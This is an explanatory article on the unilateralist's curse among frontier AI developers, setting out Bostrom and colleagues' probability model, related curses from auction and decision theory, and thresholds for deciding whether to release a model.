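# The unilateralist's curse among independent AI developers

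## What the unilateralist's curse is and which AI decisions it concerns

The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several people or organisations can, without the others' agreement, take a step that affects everyone. If the step is harmful, it happens too often, because only one actor has to mistake it for a good idea. This can happen even when every member of the group is honest and wants the best for everyone.

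Suppose that six companies have each trained an AI model that is very good at finding flaws in widely used software and writing programs to exploit them. Each company could publish its model for anyone to download. This would help both the people who repair software and criminals, and each company has to guess which group would gain more. Five conclude that criminals would, and keep their models private. The sixth narrowly concludes the opposite and publishes. Everybody now has the capability, as if all six had published. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that it would hold back a model named Mythos on roughly these grounds, and Mint (2026) expected its rivals to build models with similar hacking skills eventually.

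If the sixth company is right and the other five are wrong, the outcome is good. The problem arises when release is a mistake. Six honest estimates will scatter around the truth, some too pessimistic and some too optimistic, and if the companies averaged them, the errors would largely cancel. When each company acts alone, the errors do not cancel, because a pessimistic company's decision to stay out does nothing to offset what the most optimistic company does. The group therefore ends up acting on its most favourable estimate. More companies make it likelier that at least one is wrong enough to go ahead, and a short formula gives the probability if the spread of the estimates is known. When a step really is beneficial, independent decisions work rather well, because one or two overcautious companies do no damage if another proceeds.

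*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a working paper of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, first set out the argument in full. The name is slightly older, since the paper's reference list includes a 2012 technical report from the same institute, by Stuart Armstrong, with the phrase in its title. The revised version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), was published in the journal *Social Epistemology* and kept the model while adding more historical cases. The word "curse" echoes the winner's curse of auction theory, where the highest bidder tends to be the person who has most overestimated the value of the goods, and so overpays. The actors in the unilateralist's curse want what is best for everyone rather than a bargain for themselves, but the most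 optimistic of them still makes the same mistake of overestimation.

In one of their examples, a hypothetical one, each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing fine particles called sulphate aerosols into the atmosphere. Nineteen consider it and decide against it. The other estimates that the benefits of a cooler climate exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the earth's average temperature drops by almost one degree.

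In a historical example, Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits from England in 1859 to Australia, which then had virtually no wild ones. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home", along with some hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large swathes of farmland. Austin's case fits the argument more loosely than the twentieth nation's does. His wish for hunting and a touch of home was not a judgment about the common good. Bostrom and colleagues also say that many people were in a position to introduce rabbits, but they do not show that any of the others had considered it and refused. The case does illustrate how little one person may need to make a decision that affects a whole continent.

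Bostrom and colleagues use the term *unilateralist situation* for a setting in which each member of a group can take a step whether or not the others cooperate. This depends only on who is able to act, so twenty nations that can each release aerosols are in a unilateralist situation even in years when none of them does. The curse tends to follow when each member relies on its own judgment alone.

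The *deciding actor* is the one whose choice settles the outcome because all the others would hold back. The sixth software company and the nation that releases the aerosols are both deciding actors. If two of the six companies had favoured publication, neither would have been the deciding actor, because the capability would have come out even if one of them had held back.

The argument also rests on the *common-good assumption*, which holds that all actors want the same thing and differ only in their estimates of what the step would contribute to it. Bostrom and colleagues add that the step has the same value whoever takes it. The argument as they state it therefore does not cover a company that publishes a model to win customers. They do not claim that people are in fact so public-spirited. They exclude selfishness to find out how much harm honest error can do by itself.

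When a plan needs everyone's participation, any single actor can spoil it, so the outcome depends on the most pessimistic estimate of the plan's value. For example, a treaty that every signatory must ratify fails if one of them wrongly judges it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues treat spoiling as the same problem as the unilateralist's curse, but in reverse.

### Who can act alone

In AI, the actors that matter most are the frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Some keep a model closed, running it on computers they control and letting customers use it over the internet. Others make an open-weight release, publishing the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set by training, so that anyone can run or alter the model. An open-weight release need not meet the standard definition of open source, which also requires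 information about training data. In Mozilla's 2026 survey *The State of Open Source AI*, none of sixteen notable open releases included that information.

The table lists nine developers with recent leading models. The closed entries come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a small technology site that relies on the vendors' own pages. The open-weight entries come from Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

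| Developer | Country | Recent leading models | Form | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | closed | 9 November |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon | closed | 10–18 November |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | closed | 17 November |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max | closed | 16 November |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | open-weight | 4 November |
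| Zhipu AI | China | GLM-5.3 | open-weight | 18 August |
| Amazon | US | Ergo | open-weight | 1 December |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark Open | open-weight | October |
| Mistral | France | Large 4 | open-weight | November |

The list is incomplete. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, belongs on it, and a newer American company, Reflection, announced its first open model in October. "Near the frontier" is also not a sharp boundary. Lambert, who writes about open models, counted more than twenty Chinese open-weight models that would have outranked the best Western ones if Meta and Reflection had not just released theirs. Those models come from a smaller number of companies, but the count still suggests that more actors could take a given step than the few that make headlines.

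The number of developers facing a given decision also grows over time. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, used a common index of general ability to measure how long open-weight models took to reach scores that public closed models had already reached. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had set 64 days before the Kimi weights came out. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind by the same measure. So when a closed developer decides against publishing a model's weights, another developer may face much the same choice within two to six months. That range is only a rough guide, because an index of general ability is weak evidence about any one dangerous skill. Raschka also points out that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real lag is longer.

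None of these developers needs another's consent to train or release a model. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), its first milestones are an external auditor and an internal monitoring team by the end of December 2026, and a meeting of an independent board committee by the end of January 2027. These milestones all concern a company's supervision of itself, and none gives one signatory a say in what another trains or releases.

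American law does not require government permission either. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), nothing in the relevant section of the executive order of 2 June 2026 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order sets up a voluntary review. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a bill that two members of Congress introduced on 10 November would require National Security Agency review before deployment, but it was still with House committees in mid-November.

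### The steps, and which of them a developer can take back

The relevant AI decisions are whether to start a large training run, use the model inside the company, give outsiders access through an interface, or release the model's weights openly. A developer can undo some of these steps but not others, which affects how much damage one overly favourable judgment does. Bostrom and colleagues argue that the curse is strongest for irreversible steps but still applies, in a milder form, to the rest. Undoing a mistake takes resources, the harm may come before anyone notices the mistake, and actors who disagree may repeatedly reverse each other's actions.

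A large training run is the long computation that sets a model's weights. It is reversible in the sense that the developer can halt it or delete the result before anyone outside the company has received anything, provided that no one has stolen a copy of the weights. It is also hard for others to see. Bostrom and colleagues note that the parties to a unilateralist situation may be unable to identify one another, and a developer halfway through a training run has no need to tell its competitors.

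Once the model exists, the company can use it internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Companies already do this with their most advanced models. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found new ways for a future quantum computer to attack two encryption standards, though they pose no immediate threat to existing systems. *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* (Metz) reports that in September an unreleased OpenAI system solved a million-dollar problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

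A company can stop using a model internally at any time, so the use itself is reversible, though its effects may not be. A model with access to outside systems could do damage there, and the signatories of the White House accord have promised controls against unexpected access of that kind. A company also cannot make a discovery unknown again. In early December 2026, several technology firms urged a rapid change of encryption methods without disclosing everything behind the warning. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet-security company, wrote that they could not yet give all the details, according to The Times of Israel's *‘Do not underestimate’* (2026). If several companies hold a finding like that, any one of them could publish it alone, and publication cannot be undone.

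With application programming interface (API) access, customers' software sends requests to a model on the developer's own computers and receives only its answers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists what a developer can still do at this stage: update the safety filters, monitor usage, revoke a customer's access or shut the system down. The developer can also widen access in stages, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2, which is available only to organisations that pass its verification programmes and to some business customers.

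On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that access would begin to return the next day, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the suspension also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so an outside authority can cut off internal use as well. A release through an interface can therefore be reversed for future use, but users keep whatever they extracted before the shutdown, such as a working attack program.

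No one can reverse an open-weight release. Zhang writes that once users download the model, they can copy it, modify it, run it on their own machines and share it, and the developer can neither see nor influence what they do. They can switch off external filters and retrain the model until it loses its built-in refusals. If the sixth company in the opening example changes its mind a week after publication, it can delete the file from its own website but not the copies that others have downloaded.

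## The model: how likely it is that someone goes ahead

The chance that one of the six software companies publishes by mistake depends on how harmful publication would be, how much the companies' estimates of that harm vary, and how many companies there are. Bostrom and colleagues combine these factors in a model with two formulas, which are easiest to follow by starting with one company and then adding the others.

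### From one actor to several

A step's *true value*, written V*, is its actual contribution to the common good. V* is negative if the step would do more harm than good. In the notes to their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues leave open what the common good consists of. It includes people's wellbeing, and may also include a fair distribution of wellbeing and things that are valuable in themselves. The model only requires V* to be a single number.

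No actor knows V*. Each forms an *estimate*, which equals V* plus an error, d:

estimate = V* + d

An actor with a positive error is too optimistic, and one with a negative error is too pessimistic. The function F describes how large the errors tend to be: F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x. Every actor's error follows the same F, and the errors are independent, so one actor's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. (Developers who rely on the same evidence have correlated errors, which a later section takes up.)

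Each actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If V* is −1, an actor goes ahead only when its error is greater than 1, because a smaller error still leaves the estimate negative. In general the error has to exceed −V*, which is a positive number when the step is harmful. The probability that an error does not exceed −V* is F(−V*), so the probability that a given actor wrongly goes ahead is

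p = 1 − F(−V*)

A group of N actors avoids the mistake only if every one of them holds back. Each does so with probability F(−V*), and because the errors are independent these probabilities multiply, like the chances of rolling a die several times without a six. The probability that at least one actor goes ahead is therefore

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

To calculate P, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of errors lie between −1 and 1. The unit is arbitrary, and only the harm relative to the size of a typical error matters. V* = −1 therefore means a step that is harmful by one typical error. The table gives P for steps of three different true values.

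| Number of actors | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 36.9% |

In the middle column, a single actor errs 16% of the time. The probability of a mistake rises to 29% with two actors and 82% with ten. Bostrom and colleagues write that it passes 50% with four actors, but the exact figure for four is 49.9%, so it takes five.

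The size of the errors matters as much as the number of actors. If better testing halves the typical error from 1 to 0.5, a step with V* = −1 is two typical errors below zero instead of one, and the right-hand column applies. The chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead drops from 58% to 11%, lower than the 16% for one actor with the original errors. If the typical error instead doubles to 2, the left-hand column applies and the chance rises to 84%.

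Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks that the curse "bites harder" for rare disasters because there is little data on them. Actors have to rely on theoretical models, and different models lead to very different views. He gives future AI as an example, since it combines a rare disaster with new technology and weak regulation.

If F(−V*) is below 1, its Nth power shrinks towards zero as actors are added, so P rises towards 1. The exception is when errors have a maximum size and the step is so harmful that no possible error could make it look worthwhile, in which case nobody goes ahead. For very harmful steps, P can rise slowly. With V* = −3 and normally distributed errors, ten actors make the mistake about 1% of the time, and it would take 514 to bring P to 50%. A handful of developers are thus fairly safe from errors that large, unless extreme errors are more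 common than a normal distribution predicts.

### What the group gains and loses

An average group gets V* multiplied by the probability that someone acts. For harmful steps this is

V* × (1 − F(−V*)^N)

With five actors, the expected loss peaks at about 0.58, when V* is close to −1. Slightly harmful steps go ahead more often but do less harm each time, and disastrous ones rarely go ahead because nearly everybody recognises them. So the model predicts the most damage from steps whose harm is about as large as a typical actor's error in judging them.

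Suppose instead that the step is beneficial, with V* = +1. The probability that at least one of five actors wrongly thinks it harmful is again 58%, but the step is missed only if all five think so, which happens about once in ten thousand cases. A lone actor would miss it 16% of the time. More actors therefore mean fewer missed opportunities but also more harmful steps taken.

In general, the extra good steps that a larger group takes do not make up for the extra bad ones. Suppose half of the steps have V* = +1 and half have V* = −1. A single actor takes 84% of the good steps and 16% of the bad ones. Two actors who each decide alone take 97.5% of the good steps and 29% of the bad ones, for exactly the same net benefit. From the third actor on, each additional actor lowers the net benefit, because there are hardly any good steps left to add. With five actors, the net benefit is about 40% below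 that of a single actor.

All these figures assume that actors go ahead whenever their own estimate is above zero. Bostrom and colleagues call such actors naive, and the next section explains why a careful actor would set a higher threshold. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a forum post, makes the point with a simpler set-up in which each scientist has only a yes-or-no impression of whether a paper should be published. If fifteen scientists have impressions that are right 75% of the time and each acts on his own impression, someone publishes a harmful paper in almost 99% of cases. The post argues that fully rational scientists who shared a goal would not behave like this.

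People seem to behave more like the naive actors, though not entirely. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, some with AI researchers, doctors, judges and elected policymakers considering imaginary cases, and some with members of the public playing games for payoffs. The participants had the same goal but different information. They often imposed an event that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might have known more. But people also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which made them more cautious when few of them could act and they knew the stakes were high. Frontier developers are few and often describe the stakes as high, so the model may overstate how readily they would act. However, a company's decision to release a product is very different from an imaginary case in an experiment.

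### The same model in terms of risk

People who argue about AI usually disagree about the probability of a catastrophe, and seldom put a single number on a step's total value. The model translates easily. Let B be the benefit of a step if all goes well, L the loss if it ends in catastrophe, and r the probability of catastrophe. The expected benefit is (1 − r) × B and the expected loss is r × L. These are equal when

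r = B / (B + L)

The *break-even risk* is the probability of catastrophe at which the expected harm of going ahead equals the expected benefit. An actor goes ahead only if it thinks the real risk is lower. If a catastrophe would be 32 times as bad as success would be good, the break-even risk is 1/33, or about 3%.

Suppose that six developers could each release a certain model. They all accept a break-even risk of 3%, but the true risk is 10%, so nobody should release it. All the numbers in this example are invented. A 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9. Errors in percentage points could push an estimate below zero, so it is easier to work with the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, which can take any value. Suppose the developers' errors in log-odds are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A typical error then multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7, and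 about two thirds of the developers put the risk between 4% and 23%.

A developer has to underestimate the odds by a factor of about 3.6 to mistake a 10% risk for one below 3%. That is an error of 1.28 standard deviations, and about 10% of developers underestimate the odds by at least that much. The probability that all six avoid this error is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53%. There is therefore a 47% chance that at least one of them releases the model, although each developer has a 90% chance of being right.

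The result is sensitive to the inputs. The chance that one of the six developers goes ahead falls from 47% to about 5% if they would tolerate only a 1% risk, and rises to 79% if they would tolerate 5%. Doubling the errors instead raises the original 47% to 84%. The invented spread of estimates is not especially wide. Its middle 90% runs from 2% to 37%, whereas the middle 90% of 1,321 AI researchers put the existential risk from AI between 0% and 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

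A more basic doubt is whether each developer sees a "true risk" through random noise. Researchers who combine forecasts often use this picture, but Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, call it "rather implausible". It would fit forecasters who all applied the same method to the same data and made many small errors. They think that forecasters differ mainly because they have different information, or use different parts of it. We can adapt the example by defining the true risk as the estimate that someone with all six developers' information would give. Each developer then errs because of what it doesn't know, and the curse can still arise, but the figure of 47% would change with how much information the developers had in common.

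The break-even risk depends on values as well as facts. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asked how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for an AI that made the economy grow by 10% a year. He supposed that each year of using it carried a 1% risk of extinction, and that people could choose when to stop. If every doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to their welfare, people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a total risk of about one in three in return for consumption 55 times as high. If extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer, the acceptable total risk falls to 4% or 2%, depending on how much faster. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should not start in any of these cases.

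Jones says his yearly risks are "completely made up", and his totals are not quite break-even risks, because people in his model can stop partway through. Still, the totals show that two honest developers with the same estimate of the danger could differ more than tenfold in how much risk they would accept. The common-good assumption excludes that disagreement. In the six-developer example, everyone accepts the same 3%, and the 47% comes entirely from errors about the risk.

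### Honest actors without a bias

The model leaves out selfish actors, who can go wrong in further ways. Bostrom and colleagues observe in a note that such an actor may correctly see that a step is good for itself but bad for everyone, or may overestimate even its own gain. Other writers use the term "unilateralist's curse" more loosely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to a different mechanism, in which two rivals race because each would rather win than let the other win.

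The actors in the model also have no general tendency to be too optimistic. Their errors are symmetrical around zero, and the bias appears only at the level of the group. If everybody overestimated the step's value by half a typical error, the figures for a step with V* = −1 would be those the table gives for −0.5, and even a single actor would go ahead 31% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this kind of mistake has nothing to do with the curse, since it can occur without a group.

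If everyone were too pessimistic by one typical error, the same step would appear, on average, to have a value of −2. A single actor would then go ahead only 2% of the time, but at least one of twenty actors would go ahead 37% of the time. So a cautious industry can lose the benefit of its caution just by growing. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse might sometimes be useful because it offsets a group's excessive pessimism, but they suspect such cases are rare.

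### The reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published a well-known argument that larger groups make better decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the modern statement. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half, and votes independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right then increases as the group grows (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

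The actors in the model meet both of these conditions when V* is −1. Each one is right 84% of the time, and their errors are independent. If five of them voted, a majority would wrongly approve the step only about 3% of the time, but there is a 58% chance that at least one of the five approves it. Because errors are independent, a larger group's vote is more reliable, but the group is also more likely to include someone who is badly wrong. A larger group is therefore better at avoiding the harmful step if the majority decides, and worse if the most favourable member decides.

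Bostrom and colleagues describe Condorcet's theorem as a result about a group's average estimate. The theorem is strictly about votes, but averages behave similarly. In the model, a larger group's average tends to be closer to the true value, but its highest estimate tends to be further above it. The average typically misses the true value by about 0.45 with five estimates and 0.32 with ten, while the highest estimate is on average 1.16 too high with five and 1.54 too high with ten.

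Condorcet's conditions are rarely met in full. Voters who never talk to one another can still make the same mistake because they have read the same misleading evidence or learned the same methods. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the claim that a very large group is infallible. The same objection applies to the independence assumption in the model of the curse.

### Steps that can be undone, and steps that one actor can block

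If actors can undo a step, the probability that one of them takes it by mistake does not change, but the mistake can do less harm. Suppose a developer gives the public access to a harmful model through an interface and withdraws access after a tenth of the harm has happened. With five developers and V* = −1, the expected loss falls from 0.58 to about 0.06, plus the loss from the withdrawal itself. The loss stays this small only if the developer, or someone with authority over it, notices the harm and is willing to act. Another developer may make the same mistake afterwards.

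With only the signs changed, the formulas also cover the case where one actor can spoil a plan that needs everybody. If a plan has V* = +1 and any one of five actors can stop it, the probability that at least one of them wrongly does so is 58%.

Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto its main resolutions. Bostrom and colleagues accept that some vetoes simply serve national interests, and the model does not apply to those. Others may reflect a different estimate of the common good. When the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would hinder peace talks.

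In AI, a single event can be an example of both cases. When six developers hold back a dangerous model, their restraint is a joint plan that works only as long as all six keep to it. A developer that publishes the model takes a harmful step alone and also spoils the beneficial plan.

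## Why the most favourable honest estimate is too high, and how to correct for it

A company that publishes while five others hold back is not necessarily a poor judge. But if the step is harmful, every company that goes ahead has overestimated its value, because those that judged it correctly or too harshly stayed out. With V* = −1 and the normal errors of the last section, a company that goes ahead has overestimated the value by about 1.5 typical errors on average.

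The same thing happens whenever someone picks the highest of several uncertain figures. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the example of a student's best grade in a series of exams, which is usually better than their typical grade. Economists and decision analysts had studied two other forms of this problem, and found remedies for both, before Bostrom and colleagues described theirs.

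### Bids for oil leases

In 1971 three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, wrote that the industry was earning less from its leases in the Gulf of Mexico than it had intended. Excluding the years before 1950, they thought, the Gulf had paid less than a local credit union. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) sets out their explanation. Several companies bid to drill the same tract, and the oil is worth the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates are right on average but vary a great deal, and the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most. Companies therefore tend to win the tracts they overvalue and lose those they undervalue. *On Competitive Bidding* later developed a formal model that supported this argument and extended it to a much wider range of cases.

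At a 1969 sale in Alaska, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. The evidence is mixed on whether winning bidders lost money. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen, whose results Thaler reports, found an average loss of $192,128 per lease on 1,223 Gulf leases, 62% of which were dry. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau made different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices and found that the companies made a profit. Even so, they calculated that 12 of the 18 companies that bid regularly would have earned more by bidding less.

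Bazerman and Samuelson showed the effect more cleanly in a classroom experiment. They auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. The winner can therefore be too optimistic even when the group as a whole is too pessimistic.

A bidder can avoid the winner's curse by *bid shading*, or bidding less than its own estimate suggests. The rule on the teaching site EconPort is to assume that your estimate is the highest and discount it for that reason. The discount has to allow for the number of rivals. Capen and his colleagues wrote that a company might feel fine about winning a tract against two or three others, but should feel ill if it had won against fifty.

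### Choosing the best of several options

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a person can make the same mistake without any rivals. In its simplest example, a decision-maker compares three options that are all worth zero, using unbiased estimates whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a person who always picks that option expects to gain 0.85 on average but gains nothing. The average overestimate is 0.56 with two options and 1.03 with four.

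The expected disappointment is smaller if some options really are better than others, because the best option's true value then often gives it the highest estimate. The 2006 paper's figures for this case were wrong because of a simulation error, and Smith and Winkler's *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007) gives new ones. If the options are worth −1, 0 and +1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. The figure of 0.85 for equally good options was correct. The curse is therefore more serious than the 2006 paper suggested, since options have to differ by more before the disappointment fades.

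Shared errors weaken the effect. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision-maker will pick an option with an estimate that is too high. If both estimates always err in the same direction, this happens 50% of the time, and the chosen estimate is right on average.

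Their remedy is to be sceptical of every estimate before comparing them. The decision-maker starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for how good options of this kind usually are, and says how large the errors in the estimates tend to be. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then combines the two. With normal distributions the result is a weighted average:

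corrected value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

where w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls each estimate towards the prior mean. Suppose the true values of options of this kind average zero, and both those values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Then w is ½, and an estimate of 1.2 shrinks to 0.6. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, w is 1/5 and the same estimate shrinks to 0.24. A rough estimate of 2 can therefore rank below a careful estimate of 1. A person who picks the option with the highest corrected value gets, on average, the value they expect, if the prior and the size of the errors are right.

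### Why shrinkage is not enough for a unilateralist

All three curses come from acting on the highest of several estimates, but the people involved stand in different positions.

| Curse | Who chooses | Among what | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's curse | Many bidders, each with its own estimate; the highest bid wins | Bids for one object | The winning bidder |
| Optimizer's curse | One decision-maker, who sees all the estimates | Several options | That decision-maker |
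| Unilateralist's curse | Many actors, each with its own estimate; one favourable estimate is enough | Taking or not taking one step | Everyone, including the actors who judged correctly |

Shrinkage corrects for the optimizer's curse because the decision-maker has seen all the estimates. Once they have adjusted each one for noise, knowing which option came top adds no information. A unilateralist has seen only its own estimate, so if everybody else would hold back, that is evidence about the estimates it has not seen, which shrinkage does not take into account.

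In the model, shrinkage may not change the decision. If the prior mean is zero and w is ½, shrinkage halves every estimate, but positive estimates stay positive, so the same actors go ahead. A pessimistic prior would stop some of them, but it would make a lone actor just as cautious, so it does not correct for the number of actors.

### Reasoning as the deciding actor

Bostrom and colleagues adapt bid shading to unilateral action. An actor's choice makes a difference only if everyone else would hold back, so it should estimate the value of the step on that assumption. An actor that can block a plan should instead estimate the plan's value assuming that everyone else would support it.

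The 2013 version of the paper writes this as Bayes' rule, with "win" standing for being the deciding actor:

P(V* | win) = P(win | V*) × P(V*) / P(win)

P(V*) is the prior, and P(win | V*) is the probability of being the deciding actor if the step's true value is V*. Other actors are more likely to hold back from a bad step than from a good one, so the formula moves probability from good values to bad ones.

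Suppose there are two developers, V* has a standard normal prior, and the error in each estimate is also standard normal. The first developer's estimate is 0.5, which shrinks to 0.25, so the step looks mildly worthwhile. But suppose the other developer would act on any positive estimate. If it holds back, its estimate must be negative, which lowers the expected value of the step to about −0.13, so the first developer should hold back too.

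In this example, only one of the two developers makes the correction. If both do, they need the same threshold T, the estimate at which the step is worth exactly zero to the deciding actor. Bostrom and colleagues report that T is 0.54 for two actors. To derive this, call the actors A and B, and suppose A's estimate is exactly T.

1. By shrinkage, A expects V* to be T/2, with a variance of ½.
2. B's estimate is V* plus B's own error. To A, its mean is T/2 and its variance is ½ + 1 = 3/2, which is a standard deviation of 1.225.
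3. B holds back if its estimate is below T. That cut-off is T/2 above the mean, or T/2.449 standard deviations.
4. If a normally distributed quantity lies below a cut-off z standard deviations above its mean, its expected value drops by φ(z)/Φ(z) standard deviations. Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. So A's expectation of B's estimate drops by 1.225 × φ(z)/Φ(z).
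5. V* accounts for one third of the variance in B's estimate (½ out of 3/2), so A's expectation of V* drops by a third as much, which is 0.408 × φ(z)/Φ(z).

At the threshold, this drop exactly cancels the T/2 that A started with, so

T = 0.8165 × φ(T/2.449) / Φ(T/2.449)

If we try T = 0.54 on the right-hand side, φ is 0.389 and Φ is 0.587, and the result is 0.54 again.

Bostrom and colleagues give a threshold of 1 for four actors. For any number of actors N, a convenient approximation is the T at which a step whose true value is zero would go ahead half the time, so that Φ(T)^N = ½. This gives 0.54 for two actors, 1.00 for four and 1.23 for six, all within about 0.01 of the exact answers.

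### What the threshold achieves

The table shows the probability that at least one of four actors takes the step, both when each goes ahead on any positive estimate and when each uses the threshold of 1.

| True value of the step | Any positive estimate | Estimate above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8.8% | 0.5% |
| −1 | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 0 | 93.8% | 49.9% |
| +0.5 | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| +1 | 99.9% | 93.8% |

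For a step with V* = −1, the probability of a mistake drops from 50% to about 9%. For a step with V* = +1, each actor has only a 50% chance of going ahead, but the chance that at least one does is still 94%. The main drawback is that the group misses more slightly beneficial steps. It now misses a step worth +0.5 in nearly a quarter of cases, up from hardly any.

A group with perfect knowledge would gain 0.40 per step, averaged over all the steps that the prior allows. One actor alone gains 0.28. Four actors who go ahead on any positive estimate gain 0.23, which is less than one actor alone, but with the threshold they gain 0.33. Several careful actors can therefore do better than one, even without communicating, because each has a chance of spotting a very good step.

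The correction can also be expressed in terms of risk. In the last section's invented example, six developers each accept a break-even risk of 3%, the true risk is 10%, and there is a 47% chance that at least one of them releases the model. If their prior for the log-odds of catastrophe is centred on the break-even risk, with a standard deviation of 1, and they borrow the threshold for six actors, each would release the model only if it estimated the risk at below about 0.9%. The chance of a release would then drop to about 3.5%. This is a rough guide, because the threshold assumes that a step's value changes in proportion to the estimate, but harm does not rise in proportion to log-odds.

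### Whether careful actors would keep to it

A shared rule is of little use if each actor has a reason to break it. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, studied actors who have the same goals, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and cannot communicate. He proved that the best strategy they could all follow is a Nash equilibrium, so no actor can improve the outcome by changing its strategy alone. Because the actors are interchangeable, a change by one affects the expected outcome as much as a change 1/n as large by all n of them. No small joint change can improve on the best shared strategy, so no change by a single actor can either.

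Armstrong's result applies to strategies that every actor shares, and he says the actors might well do better if somebody could assign them different roles. When the best shared strategy involves choosing at random, the equilibrium is also weak. An actor can change its random choices without worsening the expected outcome, so it has no positive reason to stick to them.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* describes a case of this kind with the fifteen scientists of the last section, whose yes-or-no impressions of a paper are right 75% of the time. If everyone publishes whenever their impression is favourable, a scientist who turns out to be the deciding actor knows that the other fourteen had unfavourable impressions, and should stay silent. But if everyone reasons like this and always stays silent, a scientist learns nothing from the others' silence, and should publish after all if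 their own impression is favourable.

The solution is for each scientist with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time. If they want to be at least 50% confident that publication is good, the right frequency is about 15%. This lowers the probability that somebody publishes a harmful paper from almost 99% to about 43%, but the group also fails to publish a good paper about 18% of the time. A single scientist would be wrong 25% of the time in both cases, so if good and harmful papers are equally common, fifteen rational scientists do slightly worse than one.

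Adding more scientists does not help. The post shows that as their number grows, the probability of wrongly publishing approaches a constant, which depends on how accurate their impressions are and how much confidence they require. The constant is 42% with these numbers, and about 15% if impressions are right 95% of the time. If the scientists require more confidence than a single impression can provide, such as 80% confidence with 75% accuracy, they can all stay silent in equilibrium, so that good papers go unpublished along with harmful ones.

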